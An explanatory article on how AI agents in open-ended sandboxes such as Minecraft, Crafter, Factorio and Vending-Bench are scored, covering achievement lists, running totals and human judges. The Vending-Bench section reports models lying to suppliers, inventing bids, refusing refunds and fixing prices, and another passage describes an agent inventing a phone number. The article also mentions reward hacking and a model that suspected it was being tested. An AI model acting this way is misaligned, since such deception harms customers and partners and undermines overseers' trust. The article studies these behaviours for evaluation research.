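# Scoring AI agents in open-ended sandboxes without a defined goal

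## What is an open-ended sandbox, and what is left undefined in one?

An open-ended sandbox is a simulated or isolated world in which an AI agent can do many things, but no built-in test determines which of them count as success. The best-known example is the block-building video game Minecraft. Simulated villages, toy islands with a few objects on them, and computers cut off from the internet can also serve as sandboxes. Researchers put agents in these worlds to learn what they can do and what they tend to do. They get a long record of the agents' behaviour, with no official way to score it.

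The word "sandbox" comes from both video games and programming. Players use it for games that let them set their own goals, and programmers use it for a closed environment where software can run without affecting anything outside. Evaluators want both the freedom and the isolation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that real-world trials, such as testing a driving system on public roads, are expensive, sometimes dangerous and impossible to repeat exactly. Games allow long plans with many steps, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, a test framework built on Minecraft, add that testing in games is safer and quicker than on robots.

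"Open-ended" has two meanings. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) apply it to environments with no fixed end state, set length or final objective, which is roughly the meaning here. The other meaning is technical and concerns what a system produces. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if its output keeps surprising an observer and the observer can still learn from it. A system can fit one meaning without fitting the other. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, had a clear goal (win the game), yet Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because during training it kept finding play that was new to human experts and that they could learn from. Conversely, an agent that stands still in Minecraft is in an open-ended world but produces nothing new.

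### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is an AI system that observes an environment, chooses actions and sees their effects, over many steps. The usual formal description comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and reward, and Li and colleagues set it out for agents built on language models. At each moment the environment is in some state: the position of every block, say, or the contents of every file. The agent normally sees only part of that state, its observation. It picks an action, the environment moves to a new state (possibly with some chance involved), and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing its next action, given everything it has seen and done so far, is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum

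r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35.

Without a reward, the agent can still act, the world changes, and the agent keeps receiving observations, but the sum of rewards is undefined.

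An open-ended sandbox still produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed, did and changed in one run. Zheng and colleagues write it as a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to a final state) and describe scoring as a function that takes a task description and a trajectory and returns a number. An ordinary test supplies the task and the function in advance, but an open-ended sandbox may lack one or both.

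A language model on its own only continues text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a harness, or scaffold. The harness sends the model a text with instructions, a list of available commands and the record of the run so far. The model replies, usually with some reasoning and then a command, such as to move to certain coordinates or open a file. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends the longer text back. This loop can repeat thousands of times. Developers call the things a model can operate this way its tools.

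Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents that run for a long time also need memory outside the loop. Nachkov and colleagues gave a small model commands to list, read and write files. A buffer held the messages of the current run and was then emptied, while a separate file kept the agent's notes for later runs. When the agent did not record that it had finished a task, it was liable to set itself the same task again in the next run. A better note-taking routine would have changed the agent's behaviour without changing the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore treats a score for "an agent" as a score for the model and the harness together.

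The same guide separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its run by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In a sandbox without a defined goal, it is harder to check the agent's claims against the outcome, because the agent's own account is often the only statement of what it was trying to do.

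### Three degrees of undefined success

Tasks in a sandbox can be defined to different degrees. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes 1,581 fully defined Minecraft tasks, called programmatic tasks. Each has a function that reads the current state of the world and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For the task of crafting a gold pickaxe, the function checks whether the agent has one.

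**At this degree, the goal is stated in words and only the automatic scoring function is missing.** *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) asked entrants to build a Minecraft agent that would "create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it". A program could probably detect falling water, but it could not judge whether the picture is scenic. Anthropic recommends writing tasks so that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict of pass or fail, and it is hard to see how the waterfall task could be reworded to meet that standard and remain the same task. A single verdict would also fail to record partial success, such as when an agent makes a good waterfall but photographs the cliff next to it. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), a paper on training for open-ended tasks, notes that a response can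 succeed on some dimensions and fail on others, and recommends recording different kinds of failure separately instead of merging them into one result.

Minecraft offers many possible achievements but assigns none of them. Fan and colleagues chose it because it has no reward to maximise and no storyline to follow. A player may shear sheep, look for the ocean, fight zombies or dig a hole, and a program can reliably check each of those. Suppose one agent shears a sheep and finds the ocean, while another fights off a zombie and digs a hole. The checks establish what each agent did, but not which did better. Somebody would first have to decide how much each achievement is worth, and whether doing one thing ten times counts for as much as doing ten things once. Simply counting achievements still involves a decision about their worth, because it gives them all equal weight.

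Some sandboxes set no task at all. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left agents on a simulated island for thirty hours with no objective, score or success condition. Some stacked blocks into towers, and some spent part of the time doing nothing. Neither counts as failure, because nobody had asked the agents to do anything. In the main runs, the agents still had instructions in a file that described them as curious and easily bored. Nachkov and colleagues argue that absolute open-endedness does not exist, since the prompt and the surrounding software always limit the goals an agent will choose. An agent's behavior when left to itself therefore depends partly on its prompt.

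The remedy depends on which of these situations an evaluator is in. When only the scoring function is missing, human judges can score the agents instead, provided they have all read the same task description. Without a description they have much less to go on, and judges asked which of two island agents "did better" are likely to make up their own task.

### Proxies, validity and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity people measure because they cannot directly measure what they care about. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for knowledge. Shah and colleagues expect any hand-written reward for a realistic task to be, at best, a rough proxy for what its designers want. Anything an evaluator might count in an open-ended sandbox, such as places visited, items made or votes from judges, is also a rough proxy at best.

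Construct validity is how well such a score measures the quality it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can inspect a trait such as extraversion directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, meaning a standard published test, as a chain that runs from a phenomenon to a task, then to a metric for scoring the task, and finally to a claim about the phenomenon. In one widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A problem at any stage can undermine the claim. For example, a model may know the mathematics but lose marks because it put the answer in the wrong format.

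Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. This is not encouraging for sandboxes, because most of those benchmarks were easier to score. Exact matching supplied at least part of the score in 81.3% of them. In an open-ended world, an evaluator often has trouble even defining what to measure. "Competence" in a world without a goal could mean reliability, versatility, inventiveness or survival, and an agent may have some of these without the others.

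A proxy score can overrate or underrate an agent's performance. Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gave points for picking up bonus items. The agent learned to circle endlessly collecting them, and it scored highly without finishing the race. Anthropic reports the opposite case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking task. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

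The boat race also illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers lean on them for control. The common short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, puts the law in terms of optimisation, which amplifies small differences between what people ask for and what they want. It takes over a list of four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

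- *Regressional.* The proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting hard on the proxy selects partly for something else. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets tall people, and many of them will not be especially good at basketball. In a sandbox, an evaluator who keeps the top scorer out of fifty runs has selected partly for luck.
- *Extremal.* The correlation holds over the usual range and fails beyond it. Agents that visit more places may generally know their world better, but an agent under heavy pressure to visit places could learn to touch every doorstep and leave.
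- *Causal.* The proxy goes along with the goal without producing it. If capable agents happen to keep long notes, ordering a weak agent to write more will not make it capable.
- *Adversarial.* Someone who gains from a high score works on the proxy itself, like a developer who trains a model on the published test.

The boat looks most like the extremal case, since in ordinary racing points and progress presumably rise together.

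Writing more precise tests makes scores easier to compare but also exposes them to Goodhart's law. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task specified precisely enough to serve as a benchmark is also specified precisely enough for developers to optimise for it. Leaving the goal vague gives some protection, but only until an evaluator announces how the scoring will work.

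### Measures of competence, and the question of damage

Evaluators use four main kinds of measure to assess how capable an agent is in such a world. With task lists, they fix a set of achievements in advance and count how many the agent completes, or how often it completes them. With judges, either people or AI models rate trajectories or pick the better of two. Exploration measures track how much of the world the agent reaches or uses. Novelty measures track how far one run's behaviour differs from that of earlier runs or other agents.

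None of the four is designed to detect harm. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for and its user would not want. Another task in Shah and colleagues' competition was to build a house in a village, in the style of the other houses, "without damaging the village in any way". That last phrase is there because an agent could build a good house after knocking down a neighbour's wall. An agent can also complete its task and still misbehave outside a sandbox. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish a simple iPhone app. It got the app into Apple's store, which would have earned it full marks on a check of whether the app was live, but it made up a phone number for Apple's review process.

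### An invented village

An invented example makes it possible to compare the measures on the same behaviour. It describes no real experiment. Picture a simulated village with 8 places to visit, 4 possible achievements and 20 crop plots. A program can check each achievement, but the village has no score counter of its own. Three agents go into it, each for many runs:

- The builder stays in 2 of the 8 places and completes the same 2 achievements in every run.
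- The wanderer visits all 8 places and completes each of the 4 achievements in half of its runs.
- The idler stands still.

The builder will probably appeal to someone who wants a dependable worker, and the wanderer to someone who wants to know what the village contains. The idler seems the worst of the three, though counting the crops could change that.

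## How much can a list of tasks or a running total measure?

A program can check each of the 4 achievements in the invented village, so the easiest way to score the three agents is to record how often each agent completes each achievement. That gives four percentages per agent, and ranking the agents requires combining these into one number. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) gives a method for this in a game with 22 achievements. Later researchers expanded the list to thousands of tasks or replaced it with a running total, such as money earned.

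### Crafter's 22 achievements

Hafner's game, Crafter, is a small survival game seen from above, designed as a faster, simpler substitute for Minecraft. Each run, or episode, takes place on a new map and ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. The player has to find food and water, sleep somewhere safe and fend off zombies, and it can also gather materials and make tools. Some achievements are independent of the rest, while others require a series of earlier steps. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and making that pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace is made of stone, which the player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine.

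For each achievement, Hafner works out a success rate: the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once. The score combines these rates:

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate on achievement i, in percent, and N is the number of achievements. The formula adds 1 to every rate, averages the natural logarithms, then takes the exponential of that average and subtracts 1. It is a geometric mean except for the added 1, which keeps a single zero rate from making the whole score zero.

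In the village, N is 4. The builder's success rates are 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, and the wanderer's are all 50%, so both average 50%. For the builder, ln(101) is about 4.62 and ln(1) is 0, so the average logarithm is about 2.31 and the builder scores about 9. The wanderer's four logarithms are all ln(51), so it scores exactly 50. The idler scores 0.

The gap comes from the logarithm, which climbs steeply near zero, then flattens. Raising a success rate from 0% to 1% adds about 0.69 to the sum, while raising one from 90% to 95% adds about 0.05. Hafner wanted this because he counted finding a diamond once in a hundred episodes as real progress for an agent that had never found one, but not collecting wood slightly more often. For any given average success rate, the score is highest when all the rates are equal.

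The score favors breadth so strongly that it is a poor guide to reliability. An agent that managed each of the four village achievements in only one run out of ten would score 10 and beat the builder, which never fails at the two things it does.

Crafter also has a training reward, which gives the agent 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, with small adjustments for health lost and regained. The reward and the score can rank agents differently. Hafner tested two standard learning algorithms, Rainbow and PPO, and found that Rainbow collected more reward per episode (5.0 against 4.2) but got a lower score (4.3 against 4.6). These differences are small compared with the spread between runs, so they illustrate the problem but don't establish which algorithm is better. Human experts scored 50.5, and the best algorithm, DreamerV2, scored 10.0. The algorithm results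 are from 2021, after a million training steps each, and don't show how well the language-model agents of 2026 would do.

### Making the list longer

Twenty-two achievements are few enough for one person to choose carefully. MineDojo, a Minecraft collection from Fan and colleagues, has thousands of tasks. Some are programmatic tasks, which a function can check. Others are creative tasks, which are described in plain language and have no such function. One is to build a working calculator out of redstone, the game's equivalent of electrical wiring.

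Zheng and colleagues reviewed the collection while preparing their own, MCU (Minecraft Universe), and found problems with it. Only the programmatic tasks are in a form an evaluator can run. Many tasks are repeats. For example, tasks 699 and 1236 are both to make a nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game. Zheng and colleagues also class many of the creative tasks as beyond even human players, including the calculator, a transport system for "your city" and a life-sized replica of "your house". Including the calculator is too harsh, since Minecraft players have built them, but including the house is fair because an AI agent has no house to copy.

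An impossible task lowers scores but doesn't affect how the agents rank, because none of them can complete it, but a repeated task can change the ranking. If the village list contained one of the builder's achievements twice, the builder's plain average would rise from 50% to 60% while the wanderer's stayed at 50%, so they would no longer be tied.

MCU contains 3,452 "atomic" tasks in 11 categories and 41 subcategories. An atomic task consists only of a goal, such as mining stone. The tools, weather and surroundings can vary between tests, so the tests will probably expose an agent that has learned to mine stone only in sunshine. A language model writes the starting conditions, and a checking step catches mistakes such as asking the agent to hunt sheep in a world that has only cows. Evaluators can also join tasks with "and", "or" and "then", or add conditions, such as mining grass with bare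 hands. Joining two different tasks with "and" gives nearly six million pairs. Some atomic tasks, such as decorating a cave, have no programmatic test, so MCU uses a model judge for them.

The six million pairs measure fewer than six million separate abilities. An agent that can shear a sheep and dig a hole will probably manage both in one run, and a failure on the pair may only repeat a failure on one of the two tasks. The sources of the list also affect what it measures. Zheng and colleagues took tasks from earlier benchmarks, the Minecraft wiki, brainstorming with experts and language models, and the game's own data, which yielded a task for each item a player can craft. A game with many craftable items will therefore produce many crafting tasks, whether or not crafting deserves that much weight.

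### Counting what the agent happened to achieve

Evaluators can avoid writing tasks by using the game's own catalogue of items as the list. Voyager (2023) compared its Minecraft agent, which acts by writing short programs, with other agents by counting how many different items each had obtained. A second torch doesn't add to the count, so an agent cannot raise it by repetition, and nobody has to tell the agent what to look for.

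A count of different achievements still depends on whether the evaluator counts each run separately or pools the runs, and neither method is wrong. In the village, the builder completes 2 different achievements per run and the wanderer averages 2, so they tie when runs are counted separately. When many runs are pooled, the wanderer leads with 4 different achievements to the builder's 2.

In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) score agents with both a list of tasks and a running total. They use a language model to generate new text-based adventure games, each with its own places, objects, characters and rules. They discard any game whose workings a language model can guess before playing, so remembering an existing game helps little. Each game has a main quest with a fixed sequence of stages and a supplementary reward that adds up the side quests completed, areas explored, different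 objects crafted and different characters defeated. They rank agents by the main quest and use the supplementary reward to break ties.

Zhang and colleagues ran four agents through six games, with up to 500 steps per run. An agent built on GPT-5 that kept its entire history in view came first in all six and completed 47.7% of the main-quest stages on average. The runner-up, also built on GPT-5, stored its history in a database, looked up parts of it as needed, and averaged 30.0%. But the runner-up earned more supplementary reward than the winner in three of the six games.

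The clearest case is a game called Mark, in which the winner finished all 17 stages of the main quest and earned 20 supplementary points, while the runner-up finished 11 stages and earned 31. Zhang and colleagues also define a combined score for their graphs, which divides each reward by the highest value any run reached in that game and averages the two results. With the highest values from these four agents, the winner gets 0.823 and the runner-up 0.824, so they nearly tie despite the winner's six-stage lead on the quest. The winner finished the quest in only 192 steps, which may have left it less time to collect supplementary points. If so, the supplementary reward partly penalizes speed.

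### Totals with no finishing line

An agent that has completed every task on a fixed list cannot score any higher, so the list cannot distinguish between two agents that have both finished it. Running totals avoid this ceiling. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tests agents in Factorio, a game about mining ore and building automated factories, by having them write Python programs to place and connect machines. In its open-play mode, agents are told to build the largest factory possible. The main measure, the production score, adds up the value of everything an agent has produced. The game sets these values, which are higher for items that take more stages to make. A rocket launch takes around ten million units of raw material, so even strong agents have plenty of room to raise their scores.

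Hopkins and colleagues also kept a list of milestones, which counts each new type of item the agent makes and each technology it researches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's running total, its production score, had a median of 293,206 over 8 runs, more than five times Llama-3.3-70B's score of 54,998. But the two were almost level on the list, with 28 milestones for Claude and 26 for Llama. Llama never built a production line of more than three machines, but it could evidently still make many kinds of item a few at a time, and the milestone list doesn't measure the scale of production.

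A running total also depends on when the evaluator ends the test. Claude spent resources on research that brought no immediate benefit. Around step 3,000, it began using the electric mining drills this research had unlocked, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. A score taken at step 3,000 would have reflected the resources spent on research but not most of the benefit.

The same models also did fixed tasks, each with a required rate of production. Gemini 2 and DeepSeek-v3 could build simple automated factories when a task called for one, but they rarely tried to in open play. Gemini at one point made more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Only open play showed this gap between what the models could do on request and what they chose to do.

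All these models are long out of date, so their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the measures. The version of the *Factorio Learning Environment* that Hopkins and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 has 33 fixed tasks instead of 24, and still includes open play. The release notes for version 0.3.0 show Claude working on fixed tasks, such as smelting 16 iron plates a minute.

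### Money in Vending-Bench

Money is the most familiar running total. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine to test whether they could stay coherent over a long period. Each task is easy, but the models often did worse as the run went on. The benchmark is also relevant to AI risk, because a system that is good at acquiring capital could use that ability to cause harm.

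The current version is *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that also runs real vending machines with AI. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. According to its instructions, the agent will be "judged solely on [its] bank account balance" at the end of the year.

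In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. The balance leaves out the cost of running the model, which was $810 a run for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting it cuts Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380.

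A final balance doesn't show why an agent did well or badly. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published in November by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays an Andon Labs finding that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a vending benchmark. The model suspected throughout that it was in a test and even recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went out of business, it took this for a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and haggled weakly. Its low balance could reflect poor business sense or caution because it suspected a test, and the balance alone doesn't show which. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it scores separate parts of the operation, down to individual sites.

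### Did the high scorers cheat?

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, it asked its supplier for a discount and was refused. It then told a competitor that it was paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them.

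The table gives each model's average balance in solo runs and the conduct Andon Labs reported. The description of Claude Opus 5's conduct comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
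| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids; ignored refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

Most of the documented lies were told to suppliers. Customers were harmed mainly by not getting refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* had already described the same habit in Claude Opus 4.6, which also coordinated prices with competitors.

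Comparing different models cannot show whether dishonesty raises profit in this world, because the models differ in many ways besides honesty. One comparison suggests that it does. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company could not find the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and that the new model also earned less. Deceptive haggling returned with the next model the company wrote up, in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. But the most profitable model of all did not lie, and Opus 5.5 lied and still earned less than Opus 5. A better test would run a single model twice, with and without a rule against invented quotes.

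In the models' defence, bluffing is common in negotiation, some of the simulated suppliers are themselves dishonest, and the instructions name the bank balance as the only thing that counts. This makes the behaviour less surprising, but the balance is still an unreliable measure of good management, because a dollar kept by refusing a refund adds as much to it as a dollar earned by selling a drink.

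### Whoever writes the list defines success

One objection to all these measures is that whoever writes the list or picks the total supplies the definition of success that the sandbox lacked. This is clearly true of Vending-Bench and Factorio's open play, where the agent's instructions include the goal. These worlds are open-ended only in how the agent may pursue it.

Crafter has a second version in which agents never see the reward. They learn from objectives of their own, such as seeking out the unfamiliar, and Hafner applies the list of achievements only afterwards. Two such agents scored 2.1 and 2.0, against 1.6 for random actions. The list did not influence what these agents did, but their scores still reflected only the achievements on it. Hafner also saw agents dig tunnel systems and build bridges and houses, none of which are on the list.

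Defenders of long lists can reply that breadth makes the choice of tasks unimportant, just as a varied exam gives a fair idea of who has learned a course without covering all of it. If so, swapping one broad list for another should leave the ranking of agents much the same. The AgentOdyssey results partly support this. Across six games with different worlds and quests, the same agent always came first, and another came second in five. But switching from main quests to supplementary rewards changed the leader in half of the games. Factorio's fixed tasks were also a poor guide to what some models would do when left to choose. A broad list of assigned tasks seems to be a reasonable sample of the ability to carry out assignments, but not necessarily of the ability to find something worth doing.

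The comparison with an exam is also weak because an examiner can draw questions from a syllabus, and no syllabus covers everything a player could do in Minecraft. MCU's 3,452 tasks come from convenient sources, so even a set that large could over-represent some activities.

Suppose the evaluator scores the village agents by a weighted average of their success rates and gives the builder's two achievements a combined share w of the total weight. The builder then scores 100 × w, and the wanderer scores 50 whatever the weights are. The builder therefore ranks above the wanderer if w is more than one half and below it if w is less. No weighting puts the idler ahead of either of them, since it never does better on any achievement. A list can thus settle a comparison regardless of its weights when one agent does at least as well as the other on every item. When each agent is better at something,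 the ranking depends on the weights, and adding more tasks only adds more weights to choose. Hafner publishes the success rate for every achievement alongside the score, so a reader who cares more about diamonds than about wood can recalculate the score with different weights.

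## Can human or machine judges score what no test can check?

Some goals can't be scored by a program because nobody can write the test. In *Novel Goal Creation and Evaluation in Open-Ended Games* (2025), Todd, Chu and colleagues asked people to invent Minecraft goals whose success an observer could measure objectively. They then tried to write 150 of these goals as programs that check a player's record, and succeeded with 100. They couldn't write one for "build a house" because the game contains no definition of a house. A person can still easily tell a house from a heap of planks, and so, to some extent, can a model that takes in images. Human and model judges can usually rank agents sensibly once somebody has described the task. They are worse at noticing what went wrong along the way, and they can't make up for a missing goal.

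### Two videos and a verdict

The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 produced a detailed public record of people judging Minecraft agents. Entrants built agents for four tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall and photographing it, penning two farm animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the style of the village. The entrants received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

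The organisers ran each agent in Minecraft worlds generated from fixed seeds. A seed is a number that determines the world, so two agents with the same seed start in the same place with the same surroundings. A judge then watched videos of two agents side by side, from the same task and seed, and picked the agent that had done better or called a draw. Comparing two attempts is easier than scoring each one, because most people can tell a half-built animal pen from a finished pen or an empty field, but it is hard to give the half-built pen a mark out of ten.

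Shah and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in their original proposal. Judges would not all give exactly the same verdicts on the same videos, and they might give weight to things that don't matter much. The organisers accepted these weaknesses because any other measure would probably have needed a formal definition of success, which the tasks lacked.

Hired contractors did the judging in 2021. In 2022 the organisers used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), workers needed an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 10,000 accepted jobs, had to pass a quiz about Minecraft, and had to justify every verdict in writing. The organisers still threw out 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as copied or irrelevant justifications.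 That left 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released them as a dataset and reported 273 hours of labour and a cost of $14,849, or nearly $5 per usable comparison.

### Turning verdicts into ratings

The Elo system, which chess players use, converts wins and losses into ratings. If one agent wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the gap between their ratings is

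gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Suppose judges watch pairs of videos from the invented village, and all are told to choose the agent that made itself more useful. They prefer the builder to the wanderer 70% of the time, which gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, and a gap of about 147 points. They prefer the wanderer to the idler 80% of the time, a gap of 241 points, and the builder to the idler 90% of the time, a gap of 382.

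The first two gaps add up to 388, close to the 382 that comes from comparing the builder and the idler directly. Each gap is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so adding gaps multiplies the odds. Multiplying 2.33 to 1 by 4 to 1 gives 9.33 to 1, a predicted win rate of 90.3% for the builder against the idler. Three ratings therefore summarise all three sets of verdicts with very little loss.

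Ratings may not fit real verdicts this well. If these judges had preferred the idler to the builder, perhaps because the builder had flattened someone's crops, their preferences would have formed a cycle, and no set of ratings could have reproduced them. An evaluator should check for cycles before publishing a single ranking.

The judges ranked the builder first, although Crafter's formula gave it about 9 and the wanderer 50. These results are compatible because the judges rewarded usefulness and the formula rewarded breadth, but a reader who saw only one result would view the wanderer very differently from a reader who saw only the other.

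Only the differences between Elo ratings matter. The idler could have 1,000 points, the wanderer 1,241 and the builder about 1,385, and adding 500 to each would leave the predicted win rates the same. These ratings could come from three excellent agents or three hopeless ones. In one of the waterfall comparisons that Milani and colleagues reproduce, the judge wrote that the left player could not get up the side of a mountain. The right player hadn't finished the task either, but "at least they seemed to know how to navigate and move around". This counted as a win, just as a superb waterfall beating a good one would have.

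Draws also cause trouble, because an agent's Elo lead depends on how the evaluator counts them. Elo normally treats a draw as half a win. An agent that wins 15% of its comparisons, loses 5% and draws the rest then scores 55%, which puts it 35 points ahead. If the evaluator discards the draws, the same agent wins 75% of the remaining comparisons and leads by 191 points.

BASALT used TrueSkill, a rating system developed for online games. TrueSkill tracks an estimate of each agent's skill (the mean) and the uncertainty of that estimate (the standard deviation). A win raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's. The change is larger when the result is surprising or the rating is still uncertain, and the uncertainty generally shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The organisers also used these uncertainties to choose which pair to show next, picking the comparison likely to be most informative.

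To combine the four tasks, they rescaled each agent's mean rating x on a task:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here μ is the average of the agents' ratings on that task and σ is their standard deviation. The final score is the average over the four tasks. Dividing by σ keeps a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the result. The minimum of 1 avoids exaggerating chance differences when all the agents behave alike and σ is close to zero. This was the case for house-building in 2021, where nobody made much progress and all the listed scores fell between −0.12 and 0.18.

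### The results, and how far they carry

Judges in the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition called a draw in 80% of comparisons. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, thought a second round of judging might well have reordered them. The provisional public leaderboard, based on too few comparisons, had shown a completely different ranking from the final one.

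The winning team, KAIROS, also owed its place to a single task, the waterfall, on which it scored 2.81. It scored close to zero on the other three. Without the waterfall, its average would have been slightly below zero and it would have come fourth. As with a programmatic list, the ranking depended on the weight given to each task.

In 2022 the share of draws fell to between 27.8% (finding a cave) and 44.2% (the animal pen). The agents may have become easier to tell apart, but the judges had also changed, and Milani and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the difference.

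They also put two expert players and an agent that pressed buttons at random through the same judging:

| Player | Average score, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the best program | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, the runner-up | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline, trained to imitate people | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

The experts and the random agent partly make up for the missing zero point by showing that GoUp did far better than chance but still fell well short of a competent person. Scores cannot be compared across years, however, because each one describes an agent's position relative to the others scored that year. GoUp's 0.73 is therefore not evidence of progress over the 0.67 that won in 2021.

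These results are old, but Minecraft agents still struggled with this kind of task in 2025. Zheng and colleagues asked four agents to build a waterfall, and their average task progress ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the four, STEVE-1, which follows written instructions, made 38.4% progress on tasks that a program can check and 22.6% on creative ones. All four were specialised game-playing models, so their results are a poor guide to how the general models of late 2026 would do on the same task. Those general models are much stronger on computer tasks. In September 2026, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) reported a score of 75.7% for Claude Opus 5 on long desktop jobs, which averaged more than nine dependent stages and three applications each.

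### What a single verdict hides

The 2022 judges answered narrower questions as well as choosing a winner. For the waterfall task, they recorded whether each player had made a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. They also judged which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human. Across all the tasks, this came to 27,905 answers.

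These answers showed where GoUp did well and badly, which its overall rating did not. Its program, a mixture of hand-written scripts and trained image detectors, made waterfalls almost as often as the human experts did. It did much worse on every other waterfall question, including those about the location and the photograph. A simple check for falling water would have given it almost the same score as people. On the cave task, it was reasonably good at searching and at reaching likely areas but often failed to find a cave, so Milani and colleagues suspect that the part of the program meant to recognise caves was at fault.

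Both village tasks included a question about harm, such as damaging houses or farms, attacking villagers, or taking animals from existing pens. Milani and colleagues suggest checking whether the judges' answers make sense by looking at the random agent, which should do badly on every question except "least harm". An agent that achieves almost nothing usually breaks little. An agent that does nothing at all would do even better on that question, so an evaluator who looked only at harm would rank it first.

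### Replacing the judges with a model

Model judges are cheaper than human comparisons, which take five minutes and cost several dollars each and must be repeated for every new agent. Researchers also use model judges to look for novelty and deception, so the judges' reliability matters beyond Minecraft.

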